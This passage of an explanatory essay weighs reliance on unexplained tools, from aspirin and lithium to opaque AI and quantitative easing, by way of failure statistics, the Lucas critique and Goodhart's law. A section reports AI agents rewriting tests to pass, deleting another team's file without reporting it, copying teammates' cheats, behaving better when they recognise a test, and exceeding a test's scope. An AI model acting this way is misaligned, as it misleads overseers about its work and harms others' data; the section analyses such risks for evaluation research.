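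People can discover those circumstances by dropping many objects, but with a theory of air resistance they can work out what will happen to a feather before they drop it. Friedman gave explanations some credit for this. Leaves grow as if each one were seeking sunlight, but he preferred the biological explanation, that sunlight helps leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed many other tests. An explanation lets people use evidence from cases that look different.

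### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics hold opaque algorithms to a standard that medicine does not meet. He wrote that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked. The gap was actually about 72 years. Bayer registered the name Aspirin in February 1899, according to the review *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, and John Vane identified the drug's main mechanism in 1971. That mechanism still does not account for all the drug's effects on inflammation, as Cadavid (2017) notes in *Aspirin*.

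London's other example, lithium, has gone unexplained for longer. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it helped patients with mania. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) describes his reasons, which involved uric acid, as completely wrong. Heart specialists then were also recommending lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to patients who had to avoid ordinary salt, and a wave of these patients died of lithium poisoning. Cade later banned lithium in his hospital.

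Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist, helped make lithium usable by finding the range within which it was safe. He did this by experiment, first with dogs, after a new laboratory technique had made it easy to measure lithium in blood. Psychiatrists still have not proven how it affects mood. Another review, *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, also says the mechanism is unproven but calls lithium the first choice for preventing relapses, whereas Belmaker thinks several other drugs work about as well.

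Lithium supports London's argument, since doctors learned to use it safely without knowing what it does to the brain. But they needed to know more than how many patients recovered. They also needed a warning of harm, which they get by measuring the level of lithium in the blood, so they can step in before the patient falls ill. When there is no settled explanation of how a tool works, a warning sign like this may be more useful than a long list of successes.

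London also pointed out that trusting plausible explanations has harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that removing more would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. He concluded that when causes are only partly understood, testing deserves more trust than theory.

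Under his strict conditions, hospitals should use a model only for the exact task it was tested on. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for where it fails. They should then compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow real patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. A good score on one set of old records is far from enough to meet these conditions.

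### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied reliabilism to medical AI under the name *computational reliabilism*. In their example, if a program reliably calculates trustworthy doses of chemotherapy, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even if nobody can follow the calculations. They argue that making the program transparent would not be enough, because the usual method is to have a second program describe what the first one does, and somebody then needs a reason to trust the description. This objection has less force against experiments on the network itself, such as switching off neurons.

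They list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

- Developers have checked its answers against known solutions and against experimental data.
- Its results hold up when someone varies the details of the model.
- The methods behind it have a history of success elsewhere.
- Experts have contributed their judgement to it and assessed it.

Even all four together only justify believing the output. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the program and put safety first, so the program's reliability cannot settle what they should do.

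Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Wu and Zhang also retrained it on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the faces. Durán still argues that nobody should believe its classifications, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects these with facial features such as the curve of the mouth.

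Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, suggested a simpler explanation for the high score. The photographs of people without convictions came from the internet, where people tend to post flattering pictures of themselves, so the network may have learned to detect smiles. The test with random labels could not have revealed this, because the smiles were a real pattern in the data. A test on new photographs from the same two sources would not have revealed it either.

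Durán therefore wants evidence that an algorithm performs well, fits accepted scientific knowledge, and has survived debate and replication. The requirements beyond performance make his position more plausible, but they also bring it closer to his opponents' position, since asking whether a prediction fits known science is similar to asking for a plausible mechanism. More recently, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another kind of evidence in a system's favour, that people and the system do better together than either does alone.

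### Zittrain's intellectual debt

Zittrain, who also uses the example of aspirin, says people take on *intellectual debt* when they rely on an answer without an explanation for it. He borrowed the idea from software engineers, who use "technical debt" for shortcuts that someone will have to fix later. One debt may be harmless, but he worries about what happens when unexplained answers pile up and systems begin to act on one another's outputs.

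In a 2019 article he used a case from 2011, in which two online booksellers let programs set the price of a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if someone ordered it. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate a $20 book passes $1 million after 46 rounds, and the textbook's price reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in.

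Both rules were simple, so this example doesn't really involve unexplained tools. Each seller could have understood his own program perfectly and still not foreseen the problem, but anyone who saw both rules could have found it with a single multiplication. If the rules were replaced by two large networks, no such calculation would be available, and a separate track record for each wouldn't show how the two would behave together.

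Defenders of track records can answer that refusing to use aspirin until its mechanism was explained in 1971 would have left many people in pain for no benefit. Researchers can also study a drug while people are using it. Once researchers understood how aspirin acts on blood platelets, they could explain why low doses prevent clots. Zittrain accepts that people will often have to take on intellectual debt, and wants them to keep track of it. He also fears that if unexplained answers are good enough to sell, less money will go to finding explanations.

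### Rudin's case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. She thought that the supposed cost in accuracy was often a myth. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin and her colleagues got about the same accuracy on data from Florida with three rules. They predicted an arrest within two years for anyone who was

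- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Rudin also distrusted explanations added to a black box afterwards. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which those are.

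Durán and Jongsma reply that demanding interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even rough explanations can help doctors and AI systems reach more accurate decisions together. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes two tests of robustness to tell good explanations from bad ones. It cites studies in which failing one of the tests undermined trust, but says researchers still have to find out how strongly passing them correlates with being correct.

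Rudin's advice works best for data that fit in a table with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of convictions. No known short list of rules can translate a letter or describe a photograph as well as a large network can. Her argument still adds a step that premise 3 leaves out, which is that before relying on a poorly understood tool because of its record, people should find out whether one they understand would do as well.

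A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. In the hospital records that Rich Caruana and colleagues had, patients with asthma really were less likely to die than others, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in great danger. The researchers noticed the pattern because it was easy to see in simpler models trained on such records, and they chose a readable model over the more accurate network.

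London replied, correctly, that the low figure was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. But the network's record on past patients would have looked excellent, and somebody had to read a model to discover that the figure assumed the usual care.

### Evidence of a mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish that one thing causes another, doctors need both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that some mechanism connects them. An association alone could have another explanation.

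Russo and Williamson discussed Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. About 11% of the mothers there died in 1846, and about 1% did in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because germ theory did not yet exist and nobody could explain how dirty hands might cause childbed fever. Russo and Williamson took this as evidence that medicine requires a mechanism. Their critics can argue the opposite, since mothers kept dying in other hospitals while doctors waited for an explanation.

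The thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, which doctors can have without knowing the details. Its defenders accept that large, well-run randomised trials can provide some of this evidence indirectly, by making chance and bias unlikely explanations. Understood this way, the thesis is compatible with giving people aspirin in 1950.

QE's effect on yields also does fairly well by this standard. Yields moved in different directions depending on which bonds the Fed said it would buy, as several proposed mechanisms predict. Wu and Zhang's network does badly because the only plausible mechanism anyone has suggested is unrelated to crime.

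### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a tool fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one failure makes another no more or less likely. The probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a run of 100 clean uses will happen 37% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate only if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

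(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives exact figures, since this approximation overestimates *p* for very short records.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

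A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 3,000 trials therefore leaves open a rate of up to about 0.16%.

Even if all five British episodes of QE had gone perfectly, that record would be compatible with a policy that goes wrong nearly half the time. Adding other countries might bring the total to about 20, but several central banks began buying assets within weeks of one another in March 2020, so those episodes were hardly separate trials.

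This does not undermine the evidence that QE lowers yields, because that evidence comes from movements in bond yields, not from counting successful programmes. The 3/*n* rule matters for rare, serious side effects. If QE caused a financial accident in one programme out of ten, 20 programmes without an accident would not be enough to rule out that rate.

A machine learning model can be tried far more often than quantitative easing, but that also gives it far more chances to fail. After three million runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that would mean a thousand failures a day. Many of the runs may also not be independent. Suppose a company tests a network on 3,000 scans from ten hospitals, and the network fails only with a certain make of scanner. If each hospital uses one make, the company has run only ten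 trials for this fault. Even if all ten are clean, up to 26% of hospitals could still have the problem.

Some failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this from a clean record alone, a manufacturer would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. Engineers in such fields have to rely on knowledge of the design as well as on tests.

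All these figures apply to future uses only if those uses are like past ones. More trials of the same kind cannot show that they will be, just as dropping three thousand balls from a roof gives no evidence of how a feather would fall.

### When a record is enough

People can reasonably rely on a record alone when they have many trials, stable conditions, visible failures and losses they can bear.

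How many trials users need before trusting a tool depends on how bad a failure would be. A hundred uses without an error may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs. The trials also have to vary in any way that might affect the results, such as the make of scanner used.

For a track record to remain a good guide, the tool has to stay stable as well as its surroundings. An aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made in 1950, so the old record still counts. A company that retrains a network has made a different tool, and Hatherley warns that even small updates can change a system's behaviour dramatically. Moving a tool to a new place can have a similar effect. Durán writes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the American market, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched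 what local doctors thought best. Conditions can also change because people respond to the tool itself, as traders respond to a central bank.

Failures are often harder to see than successes. In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, Doctorow describes hiring programs that learn from the CVs of successful applicants and then choose people just like them. The employer sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so the program's record can look good even if it turns away many able people.

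Safeguards can hide failures too. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Software for an earlier model, the Therac-20, had contained one of the same faults, but physical safety devices, which the Therac-25 lacked, had kept it from hurting anyone. Anyone who judged the software by the Therac-20's clean record was judging the software and the safety devices together.

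Finally, a good track record is enough only if the people relying on the tool can survive the failures that the record doesn't rule out. A spam filter that loses one message in a thousand is a nuisance, but a program that sets a fatal dose for one patient in a thousand is intolerable unless a pharmacist checks its work. The failures must also be bearable for the people they harm, who may have had no say in using the tool.

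Premise 3 is therefore true of some tools and false of others. A spam filter easily meets all four conditions. A network that reads routine scans can meet them in the hospital that tested it, if doctors later find out which diagnoses were wrong. QE does not meet them, because it has had few trials under changing conditions and its effects on inflation are hard to separate from everything else that moves prices. Central bankers had good reasons to use it, but its record was only one of them. They also had few alternatives and some theory about how it might work.

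## Why tests can stop predicting how a tool behaves

A test result is a good guide to a tool's behavior only while whatever produced the result stays the same. Conditions may change after the test, or people may learn about the tool and behave differently. Someone may also start aiming for a higher test score and raise it without improving what the test was supposed to measure. Central banks and people who build machine learning models have run into all of these problems.

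### When conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which a tool was tested and those in which it is used. John Zech and colleagues documented a clear case in 2018. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from a government research hospital near Washington. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from these two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

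The researchers found a likely reason in the hospital systems the X-rays came from, which a network could identify almost perfectly. Someone who knew only the hospital system, and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every patient at the other hospital, would have scored 0.861. The pneumonia network could have learned the same shortcut, which does not work in Indiana. Testing it on X-rays held back from training did not expose the problem because the shortcut works on those too.

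A test on later data can catch failures that an ordinary test misses. In *Revised and Extended Remarks* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a large technology company that tried to predict from e-mail activity which employees were satisfied and which would leave. The model seemed to work very well on its training data but was useless on the next year's data, so the company never used it. The staff's habits may have changed, or the model may only have memorised chance patterns in the first year's data. Shalizi concluded that such systems work on more data from the environment they were trained in but not in new environments. That was too sweeping even as a rule of thumb, and today's language models handle many tasks nobody trained them for, but it is still hard to predict which changes will make a given model fail.

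Economists face a similar problem with QE, because many of the purchases they have studied began in a crisis. The portfolio-balance account gives a reason to expect the same purchase to have less effect in calm markets. Suppose the earlier example describes a calm market, where buying 40% of the traders' bonds cut the premium they demanded by 0.4 percentage points, from 1 to 0.6. Suppose also that in a crisis traders dislike risk twice as much and the variance of bond returns is one and a half times as large. The premium is proportional to both, so it starts at 3 points, and the same purchase cuts it by 1.2 points, to 1.8. An economist who had measured QE only in the crisis would then expect three times its actual effect in calm markets.

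American yields fit this pattern. On the main announcement days, they fell by roughly 50 basis points per trillion dollars of the Fed's first programme, launched in the panic of 2008. They fell by 30 per trillion of the second, a $600 billion programme announced in calmer markets in 2010. But traders had largely expected the second programme, which may also explain the difference.

Most of the data used to train machine learning models of the financial system usually come from calm years. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Crises share broad causes, such as heavy borrowing, but their details differ. In 2008 much of the damage spread through securities built from risky American mortgages, and the authorities recognised how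 important these were only afterwards. Data from earlier crises would have given a model little basis for singling them out.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists measure between a policy and its results will change when the policy changes, because they depend partly on people's expectations. His main example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. It seemed to show that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation.

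Higher inflation reduced unemployment only while it was a surprise. A firm that can charge 5% more than it expected, while its wages stay the same, has a reason to hire. If everyone expects 5% inflation, workers ask for 5% more pay, and the firm has no reason to hire. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, when governments tried to use the Phillips curve, wage bargaining and price setting changed, and further stimulus raised inflation without reducing unemployment. The 1970s are not a clean test because oil prices also jumped, but the argument does not depend on that decade.

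Lucas accepted that a model built on past relations could forecast well in the short term, but he objected to using it to compare new policies. In the models he criticised, an economist could change the policy rule, but the simulated people went on expecting the old one.

The same thing can happen with bond purchases. Suppose a central bank has several times bought £50 billion of bonds without warning, and each time yields fell by 20 basis points. An economist concludes that a £50 billion purchase lowers yields by 20 points. The bank then announces a rule: it will buy £50 billion whenever unemployment passes 6%. As unemployment climbs towards 6%, traders come to think a purchase is 90% likely, and they buy bonds in advance. If traders care only about the average outcome,

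fall in yields on the day = full effect × (1 − probability traders gave to the purchase)

| Probability of a purchase | Fall before the day | Fall on the day if the bank buys | Rise on the day if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 18 |

When the bank buys, yields fall by only 2 points on the day, a tenth of what the economist's old equation predicts. Yields are still 20 points lower than they would have been without the policy, but someone who watched only that day might conclude that purchases no longer work. Yields will also now jump by 18 points if the bank decides against buying, a danger that the rule created and that no earlier purchase could have revealed.

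Correcting for expectations is harder than the formula suggests. In 2010, dealers had put the chance of new purchases at 88%, and yields fell 18 points. Taken literally, the formula implies a full effect of 150 points, which is hard to believe for a programme about a third the size of the first. If the true probability was 70%, the full effect would be 60 points. An event study therefore needs an accurate measure of what traders expected as well as an accurate record of yields.

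A rule can also change the full effect, because it gives investors the kind of insurance that Haddad and colleagues described. An economist who studied only isolated surprise purchases would miss that part of the effect.

The same criticism applies to machine learning wherever people react to a model's decisions. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, which then performs worse than it did on last month's messages. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the point to a financial authority that asks an AI system how to handle a crisis. The system learns from past crises, but each rescue changes what banks expect in the next crisis. If the authority rescues one kind of lender, others may take bigger risks in the hope of the same treatment, and the old data will not contain that behaviour.

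### Models of behaviour and natural experiments

Lucas thought that only a model of the underlying behaviour would stay accurate after a change of policy. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains that he wanted models built on "deep parameters": people's tastes, firms' technology, and the limits on their resources. One such parameter is how much savers dislike risk. An economist who knew it could work out how savers would respond to a policy that no government had tried. Williamson complained that the Fed lacked this kind of model.

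*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* was an early, less radical response. It kept two existing models of the American economy but replaced their fixed expectations, so that the people in the simulation expected whatever the model itself predicted under the new policy. This repairs the most obvious fault with little extra work, but it leaves every other equation unchanged, including any that the new policy would also have altered.

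Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own method of modelling behaviour fails his test. The method assumes that people form sensible expectations about policy, but it then studies a permanent change in policy as though nobody had thought it possible. Sensible people would have given the change some probability and acted on it beforehand, as traders do in the bond example. Grossman proposed modelling the policymakers' choices as well. Even the deep parameters may change, since traders seem to dislike risk more after a crash.

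Researchers can also get around the problem by using natural experiments, in which chance or an unrelated rule decides when a policy applies. The Bank of Japan's threshold for buying shares provided one. If the policy changes, researchers can repeat the measurement to see whether the effect has changed too. Fukui and Yagasaki did this and found that it had.

A natural experiment can measure the effect of a new policy only once the policy is running, but a central bank has to choose the policy beforehand. Brunnermeier remarks that the recent "credibility revolution" in economics, the move towards identifying causes more carefully, still relies on simple models of behaviour. A researcher who knows how one day's share purchases affected prices needs some account of how investors adjust to predict the effect of a year of purchases. Natural experiments can still show that a model is wrong. The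 Japanese results contradicted models in which share purchases leave bond yields unchanged, so a central bank planning something new has reason to distrust those models.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made his best-known remark about a practical failure in monetary policy. In the 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money, because the two had moved together in past data. The relation then broke down. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock and the boom and bust in property, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets.

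At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blog post *Goodharts Law* (2018) reprints his own account, in which he says he meant it as a humorous aside.

An invented example shows how such a collapse can happen. People hold £100 billion in bank deposits, and for years total spending has risen and fallen with deposits. The government limits the growth of deposits to hold spending down. Banks respond with accounts that fall just outside the official definition of a deposit, and customers move £10 billion into them. Measured deposits fall by a tenth, even though nobody plans to spend less.

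Britain adopted a target for £M3, a measure of cash and sterling bank deposits, when it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in December 1976. Margaret Thatcher's government kept targeting it after 1979. In the early 1980s £M3 grew much faster than the target allowed, and inflation fell anyway.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns real relations that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Money and spending, for example, really did move together, given how banks then did business. The law is easily confused with the claim that the old relation was a coincidence.

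Goodhart's Law is too strong if taken literally. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) offers hand-washing as a counterexample. People who washed their hands more caught fewer infections, and governments then required cooks to do it. Hand-washing still prevents disease, because germs do not respond to government rules. But if inspectors judged restaurants by how much soap they bought, some restaurants would buy soap and leave it in the cupboard. Soap purchases predict better health only if cooks use the soap, and the inspections would give their employers a reason to buy it whether or not it gets used.

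### Reward hacking

Some models learn by trial and error. They attempt a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing the task properly.

Suppose a coding model is trained to make a faulty program pass its tests. At first, 2% of its attempts repair the program and 4% rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Both kinds of attempt get full marks, so two thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training reinforces cheating more often than repair. The score rises steadily, and an engineer who looked only at the score would think the model was learning to program.

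In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in this way when they act as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

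Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Rates vary so much within Google that a buyer can learn little from the maker's name and has to look up the particular model.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law. A public ranking still gives companies a reason to train for tests of this type, and a model could improve on them without becoming more honest elsewhere. Repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of other kinds of task, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule.

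Cheating rates can also change when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Because Vaid varied what otherwise similar agents saw, this is good evidence that exposure caused the difference. A company that tested a model alone and then deployed it in a team would not have measured how often it cheats around other agents.

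Cheating can also spoil tests of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found it in all its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. All five models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking the model is therefore a poor check. The American standards agency NIST searched records of past evaluations for agents that had obtained information they were not supposed to have. People confirmed each case, but NIST warned that its search could have missed others.

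### When a system can recognise a test

A tool can behave differently under test without having intentions. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have revealed this. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

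Language models can pick up similar cues, such as an implausibly tidy file system or a made-up company name. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which signs of being watched changed how far models complied with instructions. The experimenters designed the situations to bring out this behavior, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

To see how much it could matter, suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test and otherwise cheats at the same rate in tests as in real use. Then

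cheating rate in tests = cheating rate in use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

A measured rate of 0.8% means a true rate of 0.8% if the model recognises no tests, 8% if it recognises 90% of them, and 80% if it recognises 99%. The arithmetic is the same as for the expected bond purchase. Nothing in Gray Swan's figures suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised its tests, but a low score cannot rule this out, and neither can more tests of the same kind. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats a test scenario as a game and takes liberties that it would not take with real files.

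A dispute over one incident shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that some of these actions affected real people. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it may disappear there if it came from awareness of being tested.

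This uncertainty affects judgements about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. This judgement relied partly on the company's experience with earlier models. The limitations listed in the report included the possibility that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

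METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing.

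By METR's reasoning, the risk is low mainly because the current model's ability is limited, so the reassurance won't last long. The company is trying to build more capable models. When it succeeds, that reason will weaken, and the remaining tests are the ones METR doubted.

### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

People can use a tool well without a complete explanation of it. Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question, which includes how exact the answer must be and what changes it must stay correct under. A person understands enough when further correct detail would not change the answer by more than the allowed error. A bond trader who wants to know how yields usually react to surprise purchases may need only past data, but a central banker who is about to replace surprise purchases with a published rule needs to know why yields reacted.

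Testing is enough for the trader's kind of question, provided the tests are varied and honestly run and nobody has a reason to game them. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI suits the routine supervision of banks, where data are plentiful, the rules mostly stay fixed while decisions are made, and mistakes do little harm. They expect it to do much worse in a systemic crisis. They worry that authorities will come to trust an AI system because it does routine work well, and will then be tempted by the savings to use it for forecasting and advice in extreme conditions, where its record is little guide to how it will perform.

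Even partial knowledge of a mechanism can make testing far more efficient. If ten yes-or-no conditions might affect a tool, there are 1,024 combinations to try, but someone who knows that only two conditions matter has to try just four. Once Zech and colleagues knew that an X-ray reveals which hospital took it, the important test was at a hospital that had supplied none of the network's training data. Such knowledge can be wrong, and a test that contradicts it should usually take precedence.

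Economists know roughly what to check before relying on an old estimate of QE's effects: how much risk traders can bear, what they already expect, and what else the central bank is doing. Option prices and surveys of dealers give imperfect measures of the first two. But engineers often don't know which conditions to check when a large neural network is used in a new setting.

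## Adjusting, repairing and withdrawing a tool whose workings are uncertain

Part of premise 3 of the argument for reliance is that central banks could adjust QE as they went along. People adjust a tool by deciding how strongly to use it, and they may later have to repair or withdraw it. All three are harder when they don't know exactly how the tool works.

### How strongly to act

In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how far a policymaker should hold back when the effect of a policy is uncertain. Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by *y* per cent. It buys *u* units of bonds, each unit raises output by *b* per cent, and other events add some noise:

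change in output = *b* × *u* + noise

The bank does not know *b*. Its best estimate is *m*, and the variance *v* measures how wrong that estimate could be. Brainard assumed that the bank wants the smallest possible squared miss on average, so one large miss counts for more than two misses half its size. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to *b*,

average squared miss = (*m* × *u* − *y*)² + *v* × *u*² + variance of the noise

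The first term shrinks as the purchases approach the amount that should hit the target. The second grows with every purchase, because buying more multiplies any error in the bank's estimate of *b*. The bank can do nothing about the third. The average is smallest where its derivative with respect to *u*, which is 2*m*(*mu* − *y*) + 2*vu*, equals zero. That gives Brainard's rule:

*u* = *m* × *y* / (*m*² + *v*)

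Let *m* be 1, *v* be 0.25 and *y* be 2. A bank that treated its estimate as exact would buy 2 units, but the rule gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The table leaves out the noise, which is the same in every row.

| Units bought | Expected shortfall, squared | Added by uncertainty about *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

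The bank should therefore plan to fall slightly short of its target. Doing nothing is still much the worst choice.

Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, applied the rule to the Fed's bond purchases. He was then president of the San Francisco Fed, and critics such as the economist Paul Krugman were complaining that the Fed was doing too little about high unemployment. Williams showed that the right share of the full dose depends only on *t*, the estimated effect divided by its standard deviation:

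share of the full dose = 1 / (1 + 1/*t*²)

In the example, *t* is 2 and the share is 80%. Williams estimated from American data for 1960 to 2012 that *t* was about 2.2 for ordinary changes in interest rates, so the Fed should respond 83% as strongly as it would if it knew their effect exactly. He had too few cases to estimate *t* for bond purchases, so he took a value of 1 from a published model, which lowered the share to 50%.

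He then simulated the years from 2013 to 2022 a million times. His measure of loss, which combined the squared misses for output and inflation, averaged 25.4 when the Fed ignored its uncertainty and 14.8 when it followed the cautious policy. Ignoring the uncertainty worked better only if the true uncertainty was less than about 60% of what he had assumed. Even the cautious policy kept short-term rates at zero and used bond purchases through 2016.

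The 50% figure is uncertain because it comes from one model's estimate. Williams also found that the Fed should hold back less if weak output tends to persist by itself, and in one version of his model the reduction was only 28%. His advice about which tool to use first is more reliable. A central bank that understands short-term rates better than bond purchases should cut rates as far as it can before it buys any bonds. In October of that year, Williams (2013) said he did not see purchases as part of the Fed's toolkit once rates had risen above zero.

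### Arguments for a larger dose

Brainard's rule minimises the average loss. Engineers who design aircraft controls often prefer to limit the worst loss. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this method, called robust control, into economics. In the example, suppose *b* is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, so its mean is still 1 and its variance 0.25.

| Units bought | Result if *b* is 0.5 | Result if *b* is 1.5 | Worst miss |
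|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 (1.2 too low) | 2.4 (0.4 too high) | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 (1.0 too low) | 3.0 (1.0 too high) | 1.0 |

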